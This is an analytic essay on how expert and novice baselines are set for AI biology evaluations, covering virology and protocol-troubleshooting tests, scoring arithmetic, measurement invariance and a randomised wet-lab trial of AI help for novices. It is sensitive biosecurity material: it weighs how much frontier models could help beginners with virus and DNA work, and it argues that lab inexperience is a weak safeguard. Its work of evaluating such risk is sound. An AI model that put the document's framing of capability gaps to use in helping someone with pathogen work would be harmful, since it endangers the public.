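In several tests, people must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and expert scores vary widely between them. Experts averaged 79% on ProtocolQA, the multiple-choice set in LAB-Bench. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its questions to require written answers and gave them to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of wet-lab experience. OpenAI's *deep research system card* reports a median score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%. It also gives the expert baseline for BioLP-bench, which has 800 short-answer questions based on 11 procedures.

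OpenAI later built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that PhD scientists had used in their own labs and that nobody could find online. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Answers | Experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | PhD-level scientists | 79% (average) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Written | 19 PhD scientists | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
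| BioLP-bench | Written | Graduate students | 38.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

The change from multiple choice to written answers could explain the whole drop from 79% to 42%. Someone who can write the right answer to 42% of the questions, and guesses at random among four options on the other 58%, would score 56.5% on the multiple-choice version. To reach 79%, they would have to pick the right option on about 64% of the questions they could not answer in writing (37 ÷ 58). This is plausible because a list of options lets people rule out poor ones and recognise an answer they would not have thought of. FutureHouse recommended checking models' multiple-choice results against hand-marked written answers. However, different scientists took the two versions, so some of the drop could come from differences in skill.

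Models help separate these causes because the same model can take every test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on multiple-choice ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, a drop of 45 points. The human baseline is 41 points lower on BioLP-bench than on ProtocolQA. The model's drop must come from differences in the questions, format and marking. Those differences could also have caused the human drop, which could therefore have occurred even if Ivanov's graduate students were as good as LAB-Bench's scientists.

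Another model comparison suggests that the students may have been weaker. OpenAI's deep research system, which browses the web to answer questions, scored above 38.4% on BioLP-bench and 28% on open-ended ProtocolQA, a gap of at least 10 points. If people also score 10 points higher on BioLP-bench, PhD scientists would get about 52% on it, roughly 14 points more than the students did. But different questions may be hard for people and for models. OpenAI also considers BioLP-bench contaminated, meaning that models may have already been exposed to its questions or answers, although it saw no sign that the system had found solutions by browsing.

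Using students instead of PhD scientists could therefore have lowered the score by anywhere from zero to about 14 points. An evaluator could measure the difference by giving both groups the same questions in the same format.

The TroubleshootingBench result is easier to explain. The people who took it had similar qualifications to those who took open-ended ProtocolQA, and both groups wrote their answers. Yet about four in five of the TroubleshootingBench group scored 36.4% or less, so their median must have been below the 42% on ProtocolQA. They probably scored lower because the procedures were unpublished and the errors subtler.

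### Average, best or combined?

The 54% consensus score on open-ended ProtocolQA should not be compared with other tests' averages. OpenAI presumably got it by combining several scientists' answers to each question, which usually gives a higher score than one scientist would get alone. Suppose three people are each right 42% of the time and never give the same wrong answer. If they choose any answer that at least two of them share, and pick one at random when all three differ, they will be right about 52% of the time.

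Whether a model "beats the experts" can depend entirely on whether it is compared with individual experts or with their consensus. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge on which the experts' consensus score was 80% and the 80th-percentile individual score was 63%. OpenAI found that every model it compared beat the 80th-percentile score, but none beat the consensus score.

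The expert–novice gap also depends on whether evaluators subtract the novices' average from the experts' average or from the experts' 80th percentile. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 80th percentile is about 13 points above the average, so using it would widen the gap by that much without any new testing.

A single published figure can be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give 31% as the experts' score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, while Reflection AI says 31% is higher than the median expert's score. Both could be right if 31% is the mean, since a few very high scores can pull the mean above the median.

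### How testing conditions lower an expert score

A low expert baseline shrinks the expert–novice gap and makes a model look stronger. In the earlier invented example, novices scored 5%, experts 22% and a model 44%. If the experts had scored 32% with more time and better incentives, the gap would have been 27 points instead of 17, and the model's lead over them 12 points instead of 22.

Time limits are one cause of low expert scores, since a virologist who needed an hour to find the right paper had to guess within 30 minutes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that test designers try to match the conditions a plausible attacker would face. Working alone for half an hour is a poor match, because an attacker might spend weeks on a problem and ask other people about it.

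Pay can encourage people to rush. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 per finished task, so a biologist who submitted an answer after one hour earned $200 an hour, and one who used all five hours allowed earned $40 an hour. McCaslin and colleagues describe a better scheme in a hypothetical study, which pays experts $200 an hour plus a bonus of $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 above 70% or $200 above 80%. This bonus rewards careful work, but it also gives experts a reason to cheat, so the evaluator would need to check for AI use.

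People also skip questions, as happened with LAB-Bench's long cloning problems, or receive only some of them. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any of the experts. On World Class Biology, a set of very specialised research questions, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. If each question is marked right or wrong, an expert who can answer 40% of such questions has a 16% chance of scoring 100% on two of them and a 36% chance of scoring zero.

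Longer tests have a milder version of this problem. If every virologist had a 22% chance of getting any question right and answered 20 questions, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some would seem much better than others despite having the same ability, so a model's percentile rank among them would partly depend on how many questions each person answered.

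### Why did virologists score only 22%?

The virologists' 22.1% has at least four possible explanations besides the strict multi-select marking, and they have different implications for the expert–novice gap.

Specialists may score low because the questions are too hard for most of them to answer alone. SecureBio leans towards this explanation, and suggests that models do better because they have absorbed the "wisdom of the crowd" from what many specialists have written. An evaluator could check this by letting small groups of virologists answer together.

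Experts may score low because their experience is narrow. Matching the questions to each virologist's strongest areas should have limited this problem, but an area such as cell culture covers many techniques, and a virologist may have used only a few of them. The evaluator could ask each virologist to mark the questions about methods they have used. If the virologists scored 40% on those and 15% on the rest, the low average would mostly reflect specialisation.

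Some answer keys may be wrong, but wrong keys can't explain most of the virologists' low score of 22.1%. If 10% of the keys were wrong and the virologists never matched a wrong one, they would have scored about 24.6% on the rest (22.1 ÷ 0.9). GPT-5.5 matched the key on 52% of the questions, and a model would rarely match a wrong multi-select key by luck. So at most 48% of the keys are wrong, unless the model has learned the same mistakes as the question writers. Even if 48% were wrong, the virologists would have been right on no more than 42.5% of the correctly keyed questions (22.1 ÷ 0.52).

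Questions that a model usually gets wrong may still have sound answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes 15 virology questions that SecureBio chose because OpenAI's o3 model answered each correctly in at most three of ten attempts. SecureBio included only questions that at least one human expert had answered correctly, so the selection doesn't show how many questions in the full test no expert got right.

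Low effort can reduce experts' scores. If virologists gave up quickly on a quarter of the questions and got 5% of those right, but got 28% right when they tried properly, their overall score would be about 22%. The evaluator could look for this by recording how long people spent on each question and checking whether quick answers were wrong more often.

Hard questions and strict marking probably explain most of the result, because the other explanations would change the score much only under fairly extreme assumptions. Smaller effects can still add up. If 10% of the answer keys were wrong and a quarter of the attempts were careless, virologists who tried properly would score about 31% on the questions with correct keys. Novices' scores would rise only from 5.1% to about 5.7%, so the gap would be about 25 points instead of 17.

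### How far off could a dozen experts be?

Expert baselines often come from small groups, so they can shift noticeably depending on who happens to take part. Suppose 12 experts average 36% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of their average is 15 ÷ √12, or 4.3 points. For a group of 12, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors, or 9.5 points, either way. The true average for experts like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 46%.

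The gap is slightly more uncertain than the experts' average, because the novices' average has its own error. If 12 novices took the same test and their scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, a measured gap of 17 points would have an interval of roughly 7 to 27. That would show that experts do better, but not whether the difference is small or large.

OpenAI set its threshold for models on TroubleshootingBench at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts. That is close to the third-highest of the 12 scores, so it depends heavily on one or two people. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the threshold's standard error would be about 6 points, compared with 4.3 for the average score. A model scoring 33% or 40% would then be too close to the threshold to place confidently above or below it.

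Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many people. With 48 experts, the interval around the average would shrink to about 4.4 points either way. At $200 an hour for an eight-hour test, the experts' basic pay would rise from $19,200 to $76,800. That is a lot for an academic group but very little for a company training frontier models.

Recruiting more experts in the same way doesn't correct a biased sample. If all 48 experts came from the same research group, they would share its methods and blind spots, and the narrow interval would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

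### What developers should report

These problems are common across AI testing. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models in many fields. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure how people and models differ. Developers often call a model "super-human" based on such baselines.

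STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, draws on that review and sets out what a developer should disclose about a human baseline in chemistry or biology.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences from the AI's test |
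| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |

OpenAI's description of its open-ended ProtocolQA baseline gives the number of scientists, their qualifications and two summary scores, but no time limit, pay, recruitment method or confidence interval. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 42% median reflects the full ability of PhD scientists or only a few minutes' effort.

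A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. The obvious choice is to compare the model with other models, as Laurent and colleagues do with several current models in their LABBench2 results. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratcheting effect, in which each model looks only slightly better than the last while the absolute level of ability becomes worrying. An expert baseline, even an imperfect one, stays the same from one model to the next.

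STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for honestly describing a weak baseline. Such a description is still useful because it lets readers judge the weakness. A developer who cites an expert–novice gap should also report the same details for the novices. Zhang and colleagues report time limits for both groups, so readers can see that the novices had longer than the experts.

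## Does a test that separates people measure the same thing in an AI model?

Even a perfectly measured expert baseline describes only how people do on a test. People learn why experiments fail mostly by running them, but a language model can learn the explanations from text alone.

Suppose 50 people in a department pass a written troubleshooting test, and 45 of them learned the answers by doing the experiments. An employer who knows only that someone in the department passed can be 90% confident that the person has done the experiments. That confidence comes from how people in the department learn rather than from the questions, so it doesn't carry over to a model that passes the same test.

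Bench experience gives people manual skills, which a model lacks, but it also gives them abilities that an adviser needs. Virologists learn to notice when a sample looks wrong, to distrust a measurement that is ten times too high, and to recognise when they are guessing. A high written score is a fair sign that a person has these abilities, but an evaluator has to check for them separately in a model.

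### What measurement invariance requires

Psychologists meet the same problem when they take a test designed for one population and give it to another, for example after translating it. They look for measurement invariance, which means that the same score means the same thing in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the idea to language models. They use this definition:

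F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

If a test measures the same thing in people and AI models, test-takers with the same level of the ability it is meant to measure should have the same distribution of results, whichever group they belong to. For example, a virologist and a model that are equally good at troubleshooting should have the same chance of getting each question right. This would not hold if the model had read the answer to a question in an obscure paper, because it would then get that question right however good or bad it was at troubleshooting.

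Two total scores can be equal despite such a difference. In this invented example, half the questions are about what an experiment looks like when it goes wrong, and half are about facts that few people have read.

| | Appearance of experiments | Rarely read facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Model | 20% | 60% | 40% |

An evaluator can look for this pattern by matching people and models on their total scores and comparing their answers question by question. This requires many people and many models, but often only a dozen or so experts have taken a biology test, and it isn't clear how to count models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on a small number of originals. Researchers also have not agreed whether to treat a model as one individual or as a whole population.

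Most of the evidence so far comes from personality and attitude tests. An early formal check of invariance, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that models may lack personality in the human sense, or that the tests measure something else in them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews later work, including a study that gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits the questionnaire measures in people, even where the usual reliability figure looked good.

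The most relevant result for biology comes from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), which gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some ran in the opposite direction.

These findings apply only partly to biology tests. Attitude questionnaires ask for self-descriptions, whereas biology questions have right answers. A model that agreed with every statement would fail almost every multi-select question, so a virology score could be sound where a personality score is not. But the personality studies do show that a score that looks sensible and has good reliability can still mean something different in a model, so evaluators need evidence from models as well as from people.

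### How far ahead of the experts are the models?

When SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, about twice the expert baseline of 22.1%. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% (81st percentile) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% (75th percentile). The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024.

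Comparing scores on the same questions is fairer than comparing two averages, but o3's 94th percentile doesn't show that 6% of virologists are better than the model. Suppose all virologists were equally able, with a 22% chance of answering any question correctly, and each answered 20 questions. A model with a 44% chance would beat about 91% of them and tie with another 4%, and the few who scored higher would have been lucky.

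Strict marking also exaggerates o3's lead over the virologists, as it does experts' lead over novices. By the same rough estimate for six-statement questions, o3 judged about 87% of statements correctly, compared with 78% for the virologists.

Justen's 2025 comparison covered a wider range of tests, with 27 models and eight sets of biology questions, including the text-only virology questions, parts of LAB-Bench and the biology questions from several general knowledge tests. The best score on the virology questions rose more than fourfold in three years. Without tools, the top models beat the published expert baselines on the virology questions, on the biology part of GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and on LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios, where many human participants had skipped questions. Scores on three older sets had nearly stopped rising, so those sets could no longer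 show much improvement.

Justen expressed each model's lead over experts as a share of the distance between the expert score and a perfect score. By that measure, o3's 43.8% on the full virology test is 28% of the way from the expert baseline to a perfect score (21.7 ÷ 77.9). This makes tests easier to compare, since a model can't lead by 22 points on a test where experts already score 79%. The measure doesn't help show whether the tests measure the same ability in models and people.

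By 2026, models from several companies scored above 50%.

| Model | Virology questions | Model's score | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Full test, 2025 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Images and text, updated set-up | 55% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Images and text, updated set-up | 59% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Images and text, updated set-up | 58% | 22.1% |
| Beam | Text only, July 2026 version | 52% | 21.1% |
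| GLM-5.2 | Text only, July 2026 version | 56.4% | 21.1% |

The Claude scores come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card and the last two from Reflection AI's November 2026 report. Small differences between them mean little. Anthropic had recently updated how it runs the test, and Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% with the old set-up, the reverse of their order with the new one. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful. Reflection AI used a revised test, with 279 questions instead of 322, and ran only the 107 without images.

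Anthropic treats a virology score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. Models have passed that threshold since 2024, so the threshold no longer helps distinguish new models from old ones.

#### Do models and experts find the same questions hard?

If tests measured the same ability in people and models, the ones that experts find hard should usually be hard for models too. Reflection AI ran the same models on three multi-select question sets that have expert scores, so its results allow a rough check.

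| Question set | Experts | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 60% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 21.1% | 52% | 50.5% |

Experts scored 12 points lower on virology than on molecular biology. Kimi K3 had a similar drop of about 9 points, but Beam scored 3.5 points higher on virology. The sets contain only 107 and 200 questions, so Beam's difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points. With an error of that size, chance would seldom turn a 12-point drop into a 3.5-point rise.

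The comparison is only suggestive, because experts answered questions matched to their specialties, which may have helped more on one set than on another. The expert scores are also uncertain. But the results fit a warning from Sühr and colleagues that evaluators can't assume invariance even between two models, because developers train them on different data. Sühr and colleagues accept that tests can help rank models, though the research they cite found stable rankings only among models trained on the same data. They doubt that a comparison between people and a model on one task will hold on another.

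### Is the model a better virologist or a better crowd?

If SecureBio is right that models have absorbed the combined knowledge of many specialists, a model could outscore each specialist without being a better virologist. It would only have to give the answers that experts agreed on for the answer key more often than any one specialist does.

Some arithmetic shows that the explanation is plausible. If virologists each judge 78% of statements correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three of them will be right on about 88% of statements, and a majority vote among five on about 93%.

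| Who answers | Statements correct | Six-statement questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| One virologist | 78% | about 22% |
| Majority of three | 88% | about 45% |
| Majority of five | 93% | about 63% |

On these assumptions, o3's 43.8% is about what three ordinary virologists would score by voting, and Mythos 5.1's 58% is a little below what five would score. Real virologists share some misconceptions, so it would probably take more of them to reach these scores. Still, a model could get such a score by combining knowledge that is common among virologists, without any further insight.

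A single person who scored 58% would have outperformed nearly every specialist, probably after long experience with many techniques, and colleagues would expect them to show good judgement on problems that nobody has written about. Each test question needs an agreed answer, so the test mostly avoids problems where there is no consensus to reproduce. It therefore provides little evidence of whether a model with the same score has such judgement.

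#### When the model disputes the key

Models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions, which led SecureBio to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Wrong keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and a model gets 90% of the other questions right. If it never matches a wrong key, it will score 81%, and wrong keys will account for 10 of the 19 points it loses. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%, and one trained to agree with the mistaken experts could score higher.

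An evaluator could give the disputed questions to new virologists without telling them which answer came from a model. That would catch careless errors, but the new virologists might share a mistaken belief with the original ones. If the technique is harmless, running the experiment is a better option.

### What happens when the format changes

LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, shows how much a model's score can depend on how a task is set. Laurent and colleagues compared leading models on matching categories of the two tests and found that accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and category. They attribute the drop to written answers and more realistic tasks, such as finding a source before using it. The questions are also new, and some of the laboratory procedures are longer and more complex, so the change of format may not explain the whole drop.

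The figure and table questions give cleaner evidence because each figure or table is presented in three ways: the model receives the image, the whole paper containing it, or neither, in which case it has to find the paper. Accuracy fell with each step. Models had become very good at reading a figure they were given but were much worse at finding it. The first ability didn't imply the second in these models, though an evaluator might assume it does because a biologist who can read a graph can normally find it in a paper.

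The drop in models' scores on LABBench2 doesn't show that LAB-Bench measured something different in models than in people. Laurent and colleagues report no human baseline for LABBench2, so nobody knows how far people's scores would fall, but they might fall a long way. The expert score on the written version of ProtocolQA was 37 points lower than on the multiple-choice version, a drop within the range for models on LABBench2.

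We lack scores from a group of experts who took both tests. If the experts' scores fell by 10 points on LABBench2 while the models' fell by 35, multiple choice would have inflated the models' scores relative to the experts'. If both fell by 35, LABBench2 would be harder for everyone, and the change of format would not affect the comparison between people and models.

#### Low scores that don't mean ignorance

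Some causes of a low score, such as refusals, affect only models. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in its human pathogen and molecular biology sets but did very well on the ones they answered. A model that refuses 70% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right will score 18%. That is well below the experts' 31% on the human pathogen set, and a reader who treated it like a person's score would conclude that the model knew less than the experts.

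Leaving out the refused questions helps, but as Reflection AI points out, models may refuse different questions, so their corrected scores may no longer be based on the same ones. A model that refused all the hardest questions would look more capable than it is.

Formatting details can also affect a model's score. The instructions for three of Reflection AI's tests showed the answer format with a dollar sign in front of the chosen letters. Some models copied the sign, which an examiner marking a virologist's paper would have ignored, but the marking program treated their answers as missing until Reflection AI removed the sign.

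### Does an adviser need bench skill?

The argument for taking the virology scores seriously is that a model only has to give advice, not do the lab work. A retired surgeon whose hands shake can still explain to a trainee why a stitch came loose. Similarly, a model that picks the answer specialists agree on has given good advice on that question, however it learned the answer.

This argument avoids much of the problem with measurement invariance. An evaluator needs invariance to claim that a model has the same ability as a virologist with the same score, but not to claim that it gives the recommended answer to 58% of questions like these. It also doesn't matter whether the score reflects insight or consensus, because for most laboratory problems a beginner would want the consensus of several specialists.

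SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took the test whether a model that matched their performance on these problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. None of them was using language models for work at the time, so their answers were predictions.

One objection is that anyone who can ask such detailed questions is already well trained. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing expert advice. That is plausible for a patient beginner. Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't show whether beginners can get that far, because the novices who used AI received finished questions.

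The argument is weaker for longer advice than for short answers. Reviewers who worked with Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that it was very reliable for reviewing literature, but they also recorded calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten and quantities that turned out to be guesses. The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that are only superficially relevant. Few people would expect such mistakes from a virologist who had outscored nearly every colleague. However, the reviewers didn't test human specialists in the same way, and specialists also make mistakes in calculations.

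Long advice also gives a model more chances to be wrong. A score of 58% on six-statement questions corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly. If a plan depended on 20 such judgements and the errors were independent, the model would get all 20 right about 15% of the time (0.91^20). An average virologist working alone, at 78% per statement, would do so less than 1% of the time. So the model could be a better adviser than one virologist and still be unreliable. In practice, some errors would be harmless, and an adviser who saw the results could correct others.

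An evaluator could test advice more directly by having beginners describe harmless failed experiments in their own words. Models and virologists would receive the same descriptions and could ask the beginners questions before answering. Other virologists would then rate the advice without knowing who gave it. If the models still outscored the virologists, their scores on the written test would be good evidence of the quality of their advice. If not, much of their advantage on that test probably came from questions in which an expert had already picked out the relevant details.

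## Do written scores predict success in a laboratory?

If a model gives good practical advice, beginners who use it should do better in a wet lab. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, five laboratory tasks and some of the models that had beaten experts on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results.

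### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site recruited people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science, so they knew more biology than the English and film graduates who answered virology questions for Zhang and colleagues. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so refusals probably had little effect.

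Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to produce but not how to produce it, and participants had to work out which materials to request. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

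| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence (cell culture, DNA and virus tasks) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome was completing the core sequence, which four people with AI and five without it did. The largest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. Its P-value was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates in cell culture were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so even that result is only suggestive.

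After the trial, Active Site combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have more than doubled success or cut it by about a quarter, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked.

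The trial was too small to show much about the core sequence alone. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What the result implies about written tests

Active Site chose the models for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and LAB-Bench's cloning questions. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model which beats experts on these tests won't necessarily help a novice much in the lab. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, using similar models, improved more than fivefold on written virology questions. The pooled estimate makes an average improvement that large in the lab very unlikely.

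Part of the contrast arises because success rates can't exceed 100%. When 55% of people succeed at cell culture without AI, perfect advice could raise the rate by a factor of only 1.8. But this limit doesn't explain the result for the core sequence, where success could have risen fifteenfold and didn't rise at all.

The trial tested only strong models, so it doesn't show that written scores are useless for predicting how much a model helps. If a third group had used a model that scored poorly on the virology test, and only 40% of them had succeeded at cell culture, higher scores would have gone with more success in the lab, even though the best models gave only a modest benefit over the internet. Testing whether scores predict help requires weak and strong models in the same trial.

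Hong and colleagues do not report giving participants any of the written biology tests, so their study also does not show whether a person's written score predicts how well that person works in a laboratory.

The models might have helped more if people had used them differently. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model identify the problem. Yet people who used the models more did not clearly do better. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success in cell culture were 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so extra use could have either lowered or raised the odds.

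Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That makes sense if people learn much of their bench skill by watching, as Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues. It also means the internet-only group had access to some of the practical know-how that written tests are meant to measure.

Better tools could change how much a given model helps. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes laboratory goggles with a camera that films the wearer's hands and a display that warns of mistakes. If the goggles work as intended, a novice wearing them could get much more help from a model than a novice typing questions into a chatbot, even though the model's written score would be the same.

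### Bad plans or unskilled hands?

DNA assembly was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group had a lower success rate, even though the written scores should have been most informative there, because models had passed the human score on LAB-Bench's cloning questions. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

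In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compared the participants' requests for materials with their notebooks. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Hong and colleagues' original figures had seemed to support the explanation that beginners planned well but lacked practical skill, since 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the task had requested the correct ones, and only 12 of them succeeded.

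| Stage, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

About half of the 56 who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56. Choosing the pieces is purely a computer task, so bench skill did not affect whether a plan was workable.

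If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. But it suggests that a better model could have raised the success rate meaningfully without improving anyone's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and respond better to badly written requests.

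The other 17 people with a workable plan still failed or ran out of time, so practical difficulties remained common. It is still unsettled how much of an expert's skill cannot be put into words, and SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* treats this as an important empirical question. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard. The trial's results differ by task. More than half of the novices succeeded at cell culture, a basic skill traditionally learned from a mentor, without a teacher or AI, which supports that argument. Most people in both groups failed the DNA and virus tasks.

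The participants also had to decide what to show the model and notice when its answer was wrong, which someone answering a written cloning question does not have to do.

### Nobody has measured the expert–novice gap at the bench

The internet-only group provides a previously missing novice baseline for real laboratory work. Active Site's trial included no group of trained scientists, so it didn't measure an expert–novice gap. The gap in cell culture would be about 40 points if experts succeeded 95% of the time under the same conditions, but only about 15 points if they succeeded 70% of the time because they were in an unfamiliar laboratory with no instructions and no colleagues to ask.

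The closest thing to an expert result comes from the virus task. After the trial, but before anyone knew which participants had used AI, Active Site lowered the task's pass mark to match what its own staff could achieve with the limited materials provided. Under the original mark, a competent scientist might also have failed, so a novice's failure would have been weak evidence of a lack of training. This is a practical reason to have experts try a laboratory task before using it to judge novices.

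Experts' opinions are a poor substitute for their results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the trial's main outcome to predict it.

| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
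| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, and most have no special knowledge of virology. Their predictions were much closer to the result than those of the 17 virologists, who expected more than four times as many unaided novices to succeed as actually did. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were so few virologists. One possible reason for it is that people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. Virologists also write and review the questions on written tests, so their estimates of what beginners can do need to be checked against how beginners perform.

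Information about trained scientists comes mostly from surveys. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the lab. That fits the trial's results, but it doesn't show how scientists would perform on the trial's tasks, with or without a model.

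Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, called for studies of experts in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Righetti expects these studies to be more difficult to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. The problem of defining success would not arise if experts repeated the novices' tasks. Paying 20 scientists $200 an hour for all 156 hours would cost $624,000, about a third of the original trial's $1.9 million, and most would presumably finish early.

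RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial of 157 people in different skill tiers, half of them with AI. A similar trial in a biology laboratory could measure the expert–novice gap and test whether AI narrows it.

### Reasoning ability and success in cell culture

Hong and colleagues also checked whether earlier biology experience, earlier experience with AI models, or nonverbal reasoning predicted which participants did best at cell culture, the only later task that enough people completed to allow this comparison. The reasoning test involves completing visual patterns and requires no knowledge of biology.

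In the internet-only group, only reasoning scores predicted success. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning score multiplied the odds of success by 1.95, with an interval from 1.11 to 3.44. If someone with an average score had a 50% chance of success, someone who scored one standard deviation higher would have about a 66% chance. The odds ratio was 1.84 in the AI group and 1.91 for all participants together.

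A difference of one standard deviation in reasoning score was associated with about as large a difference in success as access to AI, for which the odds ratio works out to 1.79. But only AI access was randomly assigned, so better reasoning may not have caused the greater success. Only 127 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study. Those discouraged by eight weeks of failure might not have tried hard on it, or high scorers might be people who try hard at everything.

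Even so, the result suggests a possible confound in known-groups comparisons. Scientists with PhDs have been selected by exams for years, so they probably score above average on reasoning tests as well as having more training. Suppose their average reasoning score is one standard deviation above that of a group of novices who succeed half the time. Novices who reasoned as well as the scientists would then succeed about 66% of the time, with no extra training. If the scientists succeeded 90% of the time, about 16 points of the 40-point gap would be associated with reasoning rather than with what they had learned in a laboratory.

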